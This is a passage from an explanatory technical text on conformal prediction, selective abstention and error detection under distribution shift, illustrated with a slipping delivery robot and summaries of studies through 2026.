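The score can also use a model's own uncertainty estimate. Suppose the engineers divide each error by the ensemble's standard deviation, and the 90th smallest ratio is 1.2. The interval for the half-dry floor, where the models disagree, widens from 0.57–0.73 to 0.53–0.77. On the ice, where they agree, it narrows from 0.42–0.58 to 0.44–0.57, even though the true grip is 0.10. Either score gives at least 90% coverage on floors like the calibration floors.

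### When the agent acts only on small sets

An agent might act when the prediction set has one member and stop when it has more. The coverage guarantee does not directly limit how often such an agent is wrong when it acts.

Suppose the robot predicts whether it will slip. On half of the floors, the prediction set is {safe, slip}, which always contains the right answer. On the other half, the set has one member and is wrong 20% of the time. Coverage is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%, as guaranteed, but the robot is wrong on 20% of the floors where it acts.

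Every wrong single answer is a miss, and misses make up at most a share α of all inputs. The error rate among single answers is therefore at most

α / (share of inputs with a single answer)

With α = 0.1, if half the inputs get a single answer, up to 20% of those answers could be wrong. If only a tenth of the inputs get a single answer, all of those answers could be wrong.

### Coverage for each input

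Misses can also concentrate in one group. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her predicted ranges could have 95% coverage overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

A guarantee of 95% coverage at each input would be better, but no useful method can provide one for every distribution. Barber and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, for continuous inputs, any method with this guarantee must return intervals of infinite average length at almost every input.

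To see why, suppose a method returns a short interval for the grip of some floor. Now imagine a second world that differs only on this floor and a tiny range of nearly identical ones, where the true grip lies outside that interval. If the range is small enough, the calibration data almost certainly contain no floor from it, so the method would return the same interval in both worlds and be wrong in the second. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by rewriting coverage at one input as average coverage over a larger family of distributions.

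A weaker guarantee would hold for every group that makes up at least, say, 10% of patients. The doctor could get 95% coverage in each of these groups by aiming for 99.5% overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would amount to at most 0.5% of all patients, or 5% of the group. But the intervals would be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size.

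The problem becomes manageable if the engineers choose the groups in advance. For example, they can calibrate separately on indoor and outdoor floors and get 90% coverage on each. This requires enough calibration examples in every group, and it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage on groups they didn't choose.

Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group. Because groups can overlap, they give each input the largest threshold of any group it belongs to. Whether the intervals are short enough to be useful depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the groups can pick out every subset. For groups of patients who are similar in d measurements, the VC dimension is d + 1.

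If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples, n, the intervals are close to the best of their kind. Once it reaches 2n + 2, the method can do no better than one that protects every group. For images with 10,000 pixels, compared pixel by pixel, the VC dimension reaches this threshold whenever the data set has fewer than about 5,000 examples.

These results concern guarantees that hold for every distribution. If outcomes change smoothly with the input, coverage at each input can approach the target as the amount of data grows. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several approaches that have improved this coverage in practice, such as changing the model, the score or the weights of the calibration examples.

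### Conformal abstention

A language model can phrase an answer in so many ways that producing a complete set of acceptable answers is often impractical. In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed conformal abstention for language models. Like selective prediction, this method instead uses a confidence threshold to limit how often the model gives a wrong answer.

Such a limit can follow from the rank argument. Each calibration question gets a score equal to the model's confidence if its answer is wrong, and 0 if it is right. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is again the 90th smallest score, so at most nine wrong answers have a confidence above it. If the model answers only when its confidence is above the threshold, it answers a new question wrongly only when that question's score is above the threshold. The probability of this is at most 10%.

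This limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. If the model answers only half the questions, up to 20% of its answers could be wrong, just as with single-member sets. The guarantee also depends on someone judging the calibration answers correctly.

### How far coverage can fall

All these guarantees assume exchangeable data, and coverage can fall to zero when the data aren't exchangeable. On the ice, where the robot's average prediction is wrong by 0.40, the interval never contains the true value.

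We can limit the loss of coverage if we know how much the scores have changed. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the new score is independent of the calibration scores but comes from a different distribution, its probability of being below the threshold can fall by at most d, so

coverage ≥ 1 − α − d

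If one crossing in 20 is on ice and the rest are on familiar floors, d is at most 0.05 and coverage is at least 85%. If every crossing is on ice, d is 1 and the bound doesn't guarantee any coverage.

In 2023, Barber and the same three co-authors published a more general bound, which lets engineers give some calibration examples more weight, such as recent ones. If example i has a share πᵢ of the total weight, then

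coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ πᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole list of scores changes when the new score and score i swap places. The bound helps if the engineers can tell which examples still resemble the new data. But they can't calculate the bound from new inputs alone, because the scores depend on the true outcomes, as Lin, Li and colleagues point out in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2026).

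The scores can change even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied quantization and temperature, two settings that engineers often adjust when they run a language model. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Lowering the temperature makes the probabilities more extreme, so the model favors its most probable answers more strongly.

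They tested eight small language models with 12 combinations of these settings and a coverage target of 90%. In the main experiment, the models ran with 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5. The calibration data came either from those same settings or from one of the other 11 combinations. The table shows coverage averaged over the eight models.

| Questions | Same settings | Other settings, mean | Other settings, worst |
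|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

For example, suppose calibration at a temperature of 1 leads to sets that include every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the set includes both. At a temperature of 0.5, those probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16, so the set loses the second answer even though the model has no new information about the question.

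Of the 11 other combinations, two differed from the main one only in quantization, three only in temperature and six in both, so the averages don't show how much each setting contributed. The effect also varied widely between models, and a mismatch sometimes made coverage higher than necessary.

Engineers can avoid this failure by recalibrating whenever they change the settings. If they don't know which settings will be in use, they can calibrate separately for each combination and use the largest threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that this restored the target coverage in nearly all cases but made the prediction sets larger. Pooling calibration data from all 12 combinations was not enough, because it guarantees coverage only on average over the combinations. With pooling, coverage on MMLU-Pro was only 0.686.

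### Reweighting the calibration data

Engineers can correct for covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each calibration example the weight

r(x) = (frequency of x in use) / (frequency of x in calibration)

The new input also gets a weight. Its true score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score for which the weights of all scores up to and including it add up to at least 1 − α of the total weight.

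Suppose 80 of the robot's 100 calibration floors were dry and 20 were wet, and its errors are always larger on wet floors. In a rainy month, 20% of floors are dry and 80% are wet. Each dry calibration floor then gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each wet one gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Without weights, the threshold is the 91st smallest error, which is the 11th smallest of the 20 wet-floor errors. By the rank argument, the error on a new wet floor is below it with probability 11/21. The errors on dry floors are all below it, so coverage in the rainy month is 20% + 80% × 11/21, or about 62%.

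The total weight for a new wet floor is 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 + 4 = 104, and 90% of that is 93.6. The accumulated weight reaches 93.6 at the 19th smallest wet-floor error. With this weighting, coverage rises to 20% + 80% × 19/21, or about 92%.

The guarantee holds only for covariate shift and with the correct ratio r. Engineers can estimate r without new outcomes by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. But the ice is not a covariate shift. Images of it get the same weight as images of wet floors, so the interval is still far too narrow.

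Language models present another difficulty because their prompts vary in too many ways for reliable estimates of r. If a new prompt seems far more typical of the new data than any calibration prompt does, its own weight dominates the total and the set contains every possible answer. Lin and colleagues developed a method to avoid this:

1. Convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its meaning.
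2. Train a classifier to tell the embeddings of calibration prompts from those of new prompts, and use it to estimate the weights.
3. Replace the new prompt's own weight with the largest weight of any calibration prompt.
4. Compute one threshold for the whole batch of new prompts.

They tested it on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, by calibrating on one subject and testing on another. They ran all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects with each of 16 language models. Ordinary conformal prediction's coverage fell well below its 90% target on some pairs for every model, and on more than half of the pairs for several models. The new method raised the median coverage for all 16 models and made severe failures less common, but its prediction sets were modestly larger.

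The method automatically becomes more cautious when few calibration prompts resemble the new ones. This depends on the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of calibration prompt i. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is the actual number of prompts, and it shrinks as the weights become more uneven. The bounds of Lin and colleagues imply that, for a 90% target, the set contains every answer whenever n_eff is below 9 and the threshold is always finite when n_eff is at least 81.

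Coverage can still fall below the target, because the paper's lower bound subtracts a total variation term like the one above. The loss in coverage is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar scores, but checking that requires correct answers from the new subject. The method also can't correct the failure that Doula and Mühlhäuser found. When only the temperature or quantization changes, the prompts stay the same, so the correct weights are all 1 and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

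### Adjusting after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. Instead, the agent must learn the true outcome after every prediction. It keeps a working miss rate αₜ, which it uses in place of α to calculate the next set, and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of each step. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises it by 0.005.

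When the working rate is zero or less, the set contains every outcome and cannot miss. The rate therefore never falls below −0.045. If it starts at 0.1, adding up all the updates shows that the number of misses in T predictions is at most

0.1T + (0.1 + 0.045)/0.05 = 0.1T + 2.9

In 1,000 predictions, the agent can have at most 102 misses, whatever data it meets.

However, the sets may still be useless. Suppose the robot moves permanently onto ice and keeps its old calibration set of 99 floors, on which every error was below 0.40. Its first three intervals on ice miss, and the working rate falls to −0.035. The robot returns the full range of possible grips the next nine times, and the rate rises to 0.01. It then returns a narrow interval, which misses, and the cycle of nine full ranges and one miss repeats. Long-run coverage is 90%, but every interval that excludes any grip is wrong.

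Real data can produce a similar result. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight prediction tasks from a company's supply chain during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Lee trained them on data from before February 2020, calibrated the sets on half of the data from February to July 2020, and measured coverage on the other half and on later data. The table shows five of the tasks, averaged over 50 training runs.

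| Predicted field | Possible answers | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |

In a similar test on data from before the pandemic, the losses were 6 to 143 times smaller.

Set size did not reveal the worst failures, because on those tasks the models became confidently wrong and their sets shrank as coverage collapsed. Three standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but their results had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage, so they could not show which models had failed.

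Lee found that a model's dependence on its most important input was a better predictor of how much coverage it lost. For shipping conditions and sales groups, that input was a document number, and almost none of the numbers in the training data appeared again later. The top input's share of importance had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage across the eight tasks, and 0.85 when Lee added eight tasks from other fields. But the correlation was much weaker for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43). The measure also gave a false alarm for sales offices, where the top input had 43% of the importance but coverage barely changed.

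Adaptive conformal inference raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three tasks where coverage had failed worst. For shipping conditions, the resulting prediction sets contained about 30% of the 45 possible answers, which Lee considered usable. For sales groups, the sets contained roughly 340 to 410 of 459 possible answers.

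## Do confidence and disagreement still find errors when the data change?

Recalibrating a conformal method after a shift requires correct answers from the new setting. An agent can compute its models' confidence and disagreement without these answers, so both signals would be useful if they still found errors after the shift. No theorem guarantees that they do, and experiments have given conflicting results.

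### Ensembles and larger networks

Early evidence favored ensembles. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a large comparison of uncertainty methods and found that ensembles were less overconfident on shifted data than the other methods. Temperature scaling uses labeled data to choose one constant that makes a network's probabilities more or less extreme. It worked on familiar data but often failed under even moderate shift.

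The usual explanation was that networks trained on the same data have to agree near those data but can differ elsewhere. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) with 13 ensembles, each of five image classifiers. The images that differed from the training data included photographs of the same kinds of object from another source, and artificially blurred or fogged pictures.

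They divided each ensemble's uncertainty into two parts, much like the entropy split but with U(p) = 1 − Σ p(y)² as the measure:

U(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ U(pₘ) + variance of the members' predictions

For two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), this gives 0.50 = 0.18 + 0.32. The variance is the disagreement.

Disagreement was higher on shifted images, as expected. But when Abe and colleagues compared only images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for shifted and ordinary images. The shift had made the individual networks less certain, and disagreement rose with that uncertainty. Disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond the individual networks' uncertainty.

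A larger single network also gave much the same benefit as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues matched an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network that had the same average error on CIFAR-10 and on a new set of similar photographs. Compared with one small network, the ensemble and the larger network improved on largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on the new ones. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve predictions, because it is not always easy to train a single network that performs as well.

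### Detecting unfamiliar images

Xia and Bouganis (2022) found in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that disagreement alone could be worse than one network's entropy at detecting unfamiliar images. They trained five networks on 200 kinds of object from ImageNet and used several signals to distinguish test images of those objects from nine collections of other images. The table shows each signal's error rate on one of the two groups when its threshold was set to classify 95% of the other group correctly, averaged over the nine collections.

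| Signal | Misclassified |
|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 62.1% |
| Mean entropy of the five networks | 57.5% |
| Entropy of their pooled prediction | 58.0% |
| Disagreement | 78.8% |

The entropy split suggests why. With two outcomes, the pooled entropy is at most 0.693, so members with a mean entropy of 0.65 can have a disagreement of at most 0.043. Members can disagree strongly only if they are individually confident. On most of the unfamiliar images they were uncertain, so their disagreement stayed low.

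The exception was ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because a network was confident about them. Disagreement was the best signal there. This suggests that disagreement is most useful for catching confident mistakes, which an agent's own confidence threshold would miss.

Still, this test measured how well each signal recognized unfamiliar images. The networks also misclassified about 19% of the familiar images, but detecting those errors did not improve a signal's score.

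### When a signal rises

In a study of medical images, a shift in the data changed disagreement much more than confidence. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, trained three networks to outline brain tumors in MRI scans, then degraded 271 scans that the networks had not trained on. Disagreement rose by 23% when they added a strong bias field (a gradual change in brightness across the scan) and by 31% when they added strong blur. One network's uncertainty, measured as 1 minus its confidence, rose by only about 5% under the bias field, although its calibration error rose by about 25%.

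These percentages exaggerate the contrast because disagreement here is a variance, which grows with the square of the spread. As a standard deviation, disagreement rises by about 11% and 14%, still at least twice the rise in the single network's uncertainty.

A rise in average disagreement doesn't help an agent choose which predictions to reject. If dirt on the delivery robot's lens doubled its models' disagreement on every floor, the higher average would show that something had changed, but the floors would still rank in the same order.

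Shet and colleagues therefore also tested whether uncertainty was higher at the points where the outline was wrong. A random wrong point had higher uncertainty than a random correct one about 87% of the time on clean scans and about 86% on degraded scans. The degradation was mild, however. Under the strongest bias field, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines fell only from 0.900 to 0.882, on a scale from 0 to 1.

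A signal can also stay almost the same when the data change and still find errors. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, with up to 18 frames of each video in one test and only 6 in another. Its average stated confidence fell by 3.3%, from 0.832 to 0.804, and Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when its evidence is insufficient.

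Removing two-thirds of the frames made the questions only slightly harder. The error rate rose by 3.8 percentage points, from 23.6% to 27.4%, while confidence fell by 2.8 points. With a confidence threshold of 0.71 in both tests, the acceptance rate fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, but the selective risk (the error rate among accepted answers) stayed at about 9%, so confidence was still a useful signal for an agent using this threshold.

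Ortiz's other confidence measure supports the conclusion better. It uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the five possible answers when given a simpler prompt.

| Frames from | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| whole video, up to 18 frames | 82.4% | 0.871 |
| whole video, 6 frames | 81.3% | 0.876 |
| first half only, 6 frames | 77.3% | 0.861 |
| second half only, 6 frames | 78.7% | 0.872 |

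With only half of the video, accuracy fell by four or five points while confidence barely changed. These small differences from one model and 300 questions are only moderate evidence.

### When most predictions are wrong

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested much harsher shifts. They used 16 image networks, half trained on satellite or aerial pictures. They kept each network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output to label images in four collections. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity.

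Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 15%, and almost every classifier was overconfident. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of images no longer improved accuracy on average. It slightly reduced accuracy for one network under cloud and for three under sensor noise.

Part of this decline was unavoidable. If a classifier with accuracy a abstains on 10% of the images, all of them errors, its accuracy on the rest rises to a/0.9. At 15% accuracy, even a perfect confidence score would add only 1.7 percentage points.

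A fairer measure is the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus its value for the best possible ranking. The best ranking accepts every correct prediction first, so its selective risk is zero until the acceptance rate c reaches the accuracy a, and (c − a)/c after that. Its average risk over all acceptance rates is 1 − a + a ln a. A random ranking has an expected risk of 1 − a at every acceptance rate, so its expected excess AURC is −a ln a. The last column below applies −a ln a to the average accuracy, so its values are approximate.

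| Cloud | Accuracy | Largest possible gain from abstaining on 10% | Excess AURC | Excess AURC of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| level 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| level 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The excess rises from about a quarter of the random value to half and then to about 70%. Confidence became much worse at ranking predictions, although it remained somewhat better than chance.

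Lehmann and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. When they degraded the images, the internal features of the networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures changed less than those of the networks trained on everyday photographs. The classifiers that took these features as input therefore had less change in their input to lower their confidence. Among the images whose features had changed most, these classifiers also made more errors with a confidence above 0.9. Such errors made up 14% of all test images, compared with 6% for the other networks. But the features of one satellite network, Panopticon, changed little and it still made few confident errors, so stable features cannot be the whole explanation.

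Ensembles only partly reduced the overconfidence, and for one network they increased it under the heaviest cloud. This was a weak test of ensembles in general because all five members were simple classifiers on top of the same fixed network, so they used the same features and lacked the same information. Similarly, *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) found that networks whose training ended in the same region of good solutions made the same mistakes more often than networks from different regions.

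Networks' calibration on clean images barely predicted their calibration under level-3 cloud (rank correlation 0.07), so engineers could not have avoided the problem by choosing the one best calibrated on clean images.

### Unanimous and wrong

In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026) built an ensemble from different kinds of model instead of copies of one: a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a logistic regression. They trained the models to identify bearing faults from vibrations at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute, then tested them at 1,000. The ensemble was wrong on 59.4% of the 5,859 short recordings.

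| Models that agree with the ensemble's answer | Recordings | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 1,655 | 28.7% |
| two | 3,203 | 72.9% |
| one | 976 | 66.9% |
| none | 25 | 64.0% |

An error rate of 28.7% is far too high for an agent that treats unanimity as permission to act. But unanimity was still informative. The models were unanimous on 50% of the recordings that the ensemble got right and on only 14% of those it got wrong. If those two rates stayed the same in a setting where the ensemble was wrong only 5% of the time, the error rate among unanimous answers would be

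(0.05 × 0.14) / (0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 1.5%

The same signal can look excellent on familiar data and dangerous after the data change, simply because the model makes more errors for it to miss.

The entropy of the pooled prediction was more useful than a count of votes. Accepting the half of the recordings with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 40.6% to 55.8%, while accepting the half with the fewest dissenting votes raised it to 52.1%. With three models, vote counts can distinguish only four levels of doubt.

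The logistic regression's own confidence had the best (lowest) AURC in this comparison because the model made fewer errors to begin with. Its confidence was not good at finding those errors. The model was right on 57.9% of all recordings and on 57.5% of the half it was most confident about, so abstaining on the other half gained nothing. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues warn against judging a signal separately from its classifier.

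Disagreement was more useful when the models received different information. In a follow-up test, Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues trained one logistic regression on statistics of the vibration signal over time and another on its frequencies. The divergence between their predictions ranked the first model's errors better than that model's entropy did, with an AURC of 0.287 instead of 0.365. On recordings from a different set of bearings, the two models gave identical answers 2.9% of the time, down from 52.6%, while the entropy signals wrongly indicated less uncertainty. The researchers describe this test as less scrutinized than their main results, and the recordings at the test speed came from only four files.

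### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from differences in how severe the shifts were. The MRI networks lost 0.018 of their overlap score, while the satellite classifiers lost more than four-fifths of their accuracy. A fixed threshold is likely to work after a mild shift, as it did for the video questions. After a severe shift, even a signal that still ranks predictions fairly well will miss many errors, and confidence often gets worse at ranking them.

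The task also matters. Abe and colleagues mostly used new pictures of familiar objects, which still had a correct label. Xia and Bouganis tested unfamiliar images for which none of the available labels was correct. The networks were often uncertain about these images, so entropy was a good signal and disagreement could add little to it.

The studies measure different things. Shet and colleagues report how much the average signal rises, Lehmann and colleagues report how well confidence ranks predictions, and Ortiz compares confidence with the amount of evidence. An agent that abstains when its confidence is below a fixed threshold depends most directly on its selective risk at that threshold. Of the 2026 studies, only Ortiz reports selective risk at the same confidence threshold before and after a shift. An agent that only needs to detect a dirty camera can use the average signal, even if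 that signal doesn't identify individual errors.

### Estimating an error rate from disagreement

Even if disagreement can't identify every error, it might show how many there are. Engineers could then decide whether to use a model in a new building before labeling any data there. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate the number of errors from unlabeled data without an assumption about how the data have changed, so each method depends on its assumption being plausible.

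Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained the same type of network twice on the same data with different random choices. The share of unlabeled test inputs on which the two networks disagreed was close to their error rate. Earlier work had found a similar match but needed a separate training set for each network.

To see when this should work, suppose a share qₖ of all possible training runs predicts outcome k for some input, and outcome k occurs with probability pₖ. Then, for two independent runs,

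probability of different answers = 1 − Σ qₖ²

probability that one run is wrong = 1 − Σ pₖqₖ

The two are equal if pₖ = qₖ for every outcome. Jiang and colleagues need this to hold only on average. The ensemble of possible runs must be calibrated, meaning that among all the answers that a share q of the runs would give, a share q must be right.

| Runs that predict (safe, slip) | True frequency (safe, slip) | Disagreement | Error rate |
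|---|---|---|---|
| (80%, 20%) | (80%, 20%) | 32% | 32% |
| (80%, 20%) | (50%, 50%) | 32% | 50% |
| (100%, 0%) | (0%, 100%) | 0% | 100% |

The last row is the robot on ice.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, repeated the work and found that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, so the estimate can be least reliable where the models may be making the most errors. Checking calibration on a new data set also requires labels, which engineers could use to measure the error rate directly.

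*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses many networks instead of two and does not assume that they are calibrated. It builds on the observation that, for many shifts, plotting each network's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old data gives nearly a straight line. It found that the rate at which pairs of networks agree often follows a line too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Engineers can compute agreement without labels, so they can find the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

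Suppose pairs of the robot's models that agree on 90% of the old floors agree on 78% of the new ones, and pairs that agree on 80% of the old floors agree on 66% of the new ones. The line is then

new rate = 1.2 × old rate − 30 points

A model with 85% accuracy on the old floors should have about 72% on the new ones.

The engineers can partly check this method, because they know not to trust the estimate if the agreement rates don't lie close to a line. Even when the rates do, the engineers still have to assume that accuracy follows the same line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that this held across a wide range of networks and shifts, but it does not claim that it always holds. The shared slope and intercept are also specific to neural networks. Models that all mistake ice for a wet floor can agree as often as before, and the line would then predict no loss of accuracy.

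*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) looks for an upper limit on the error rate. It trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The disagreement discrepancy of a model h and a critic h′ is

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data

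The true rule y\* can take the place of the critic. Disagreement with the true rule is simply error, so

error on new data = error on old data + Δ(h, y\*)

Computing Δ(h, y\*) requires labels from the new data. The method instead assumes that Δ(h, y\*) is no larger than the largest discrepancy of any critic in some class. The new error rate is then at most the old error rate plus that largest discrepancy, plus an allowance for having only samples of the old and new data.

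Suppose the robot's model is wrong on 5% of old floors. The critic disagrees with it on 3% of old floors and 20% of new ones, so the limit on the model's error rate on new floors is 5% + 20% − 3% = 22%.

The argument for the assumption is that the critic is trained to make the model look as bad as possible, whereas the true rule was not chosen in response to the model. The title includes "almost" because this remains an assumption, and because training may not find the harshest critic. If it finds a milder one, the limit may be too low.

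The critic has the same weakness as a knows-what-it-knows learner whose class lacks the true rule. If ice and wet floors look identical to the camera, a critic that uses only the camera cannot disagree with the model about ice and agree with it about wet floors. The discrepancy is then close to zero, so the supposed limit stays near 5% even if the robot is wrong on every sheet of ice.

All three methods estimate an average, so engineers can use them to decide whether to keep the robot out of a new building, but not which of its floors to avoid.

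### Questions without an answer

The data can change in another way for language models, which regularly receive questions that have no correct answer or omit the information needed to find it. For example, a user might ask when a train will arrive without giving its speed. Even a highly capable model should abstain, because no better prediction is available.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 collections of questions, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective interpretations or outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Fine-tuning models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training targets.

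Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring is one possible explanation. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model gets no reward for learning to recognize problems that have no answer. The results come from models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

A model may fail to abstain even when it has the information it needs to do so. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. For these models, a signal from their internal state could be more useful than their decision to answer or abstain.

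## Can a learner abstain safely when test inputs may be anything?

Confidence and disagreement carry no guarantee once the data change. A learner can still have a guarantee if it sees a batch of the new inputs, without their labels, before it decides where to abstain. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved this in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) for new inputs from any source, including an adversary who has studied the model.

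The guarantee holds for any change in the inputs (covariate shift), but only if the rule that determines the answers stays the same and is in the learner's hypothesis class, or nearly so. It therefore doesn't cover every distribution shift.

### Few errors on Q, few abstentions on P

PQ learning takes its name from the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives n labeled inputs from P and n unlabeled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. Two rates measure how well it does:

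error rate on Q = P(x is in S and h(x) is wrong), for x drawn from Q

abstention rate on P = P(x is not in S), for x drawn from P

The sum of the two must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every true rule in the class.

It may seem odd to limit abstentions on the old data instead of the new. But if Q has nothing in common with P, the learner may have to abstain on everything, so no general limit on Q is possible. The limit on P rules out a learner that simply never answers. It also implies that

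abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + D

where D is the total variation distance between P and Q. If one crossing in 20 is on an unfamiliar kind of floor, the delivery robot abstains at most 5 percentage points more often than it does on familiar floors.

As with conformal abstention, the error rate is a share of all inputs from Q, so the error rate among accepted inputs can be higher.

### Rejectron

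Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, searches for rules that would contradict its own classifier:

1. Fit a classifier h to the labeled training data.
2. Find the rule c in the class that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. If c disagrees on more than a share ε of the new inputs, reject every input on which h and c differ. Then repeat step 2 with the inputs that remain.
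4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h wherever none of these rules disagreed with it.

Each repetition rejects more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε of them.

Ensemble members disagree only if chance in training leads them to different rules. Rejectron instead searches for a rule that disagrees with h, and it can do this with an ordinary training method. It gives each remaining new input the opposite of h's label, adds n + 1 copies of every training example, and fits a rule to the combined data. One mistake on a training example then outweighs mistakes on all the new inputs together, so the best-fitting rule matches the training labels and disagrees with h on as many new inputs as possible.

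The true rule is a candidate in step 2, because it is in the class and agrees with h on the training data. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs still accepted, the true rule would disagree with h on all of those, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The disagreement-discrepancy method has to assume that its critic disagrees with the model at least as much as the true rule does. Here that assumption follows from realizability, provided the search finds the best rule.

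Rejectron rejects none of the training inputs, because every c agrees with h on them. With enough training data, it will also reject few new inputs from P, the training distribution.

### Thresholds and intervals

Suppose the robot has only a thermometer and must predict whether it will slip on an outdoor path. Its class contains threshold rules, which predict a slip below some temperature and a safe crossing at or above it. The robot slipped at −6, −4 and −2 °C and crossed safely at 4, 6 and 8 °C. The classifier h uses a threshold of 3 °C, and ε is 0.1. The robot then takes ten new readings.

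| New readings (°C) | Thresholds that fit the training data | Rejectron's output |
|---|---|---|
| −5, −3 | all predict a slip | slip |
| 1, 1, 2 | disagree | ⊥ |
| 5, 7, 7 | all predict safe | safe |
| 45, 45 | all predict safe | safe |

A threshold of −1 °C also fits the training data, but it classifies three of the ten readings differently from h. Rejectron therefore rejects every temperature from −1 up to 3 °C. Every threshold that fits the training data classifies the remaining readings the same way as h, so Rejectron stops.

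A reading of 45 °C is much further from the training data than one of 1 °C, yet Rejectron answers it. Its answer is correct if the true rule is a threshold. But suppose the path softens in extreme heat, so the robot slips above 40 °C as well as below freezing. The true rule is then an interval, which is not in the class. Both answers at 45 °C are wrong, and the error rate is 20% instead of the guaranteed 10% or less.

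If the class had included intervals, the rule "safe from 3 to 20 °C" would have fitted the training data and contradicted h on both readings at 45 °C, so Rejectron would have rejected them.

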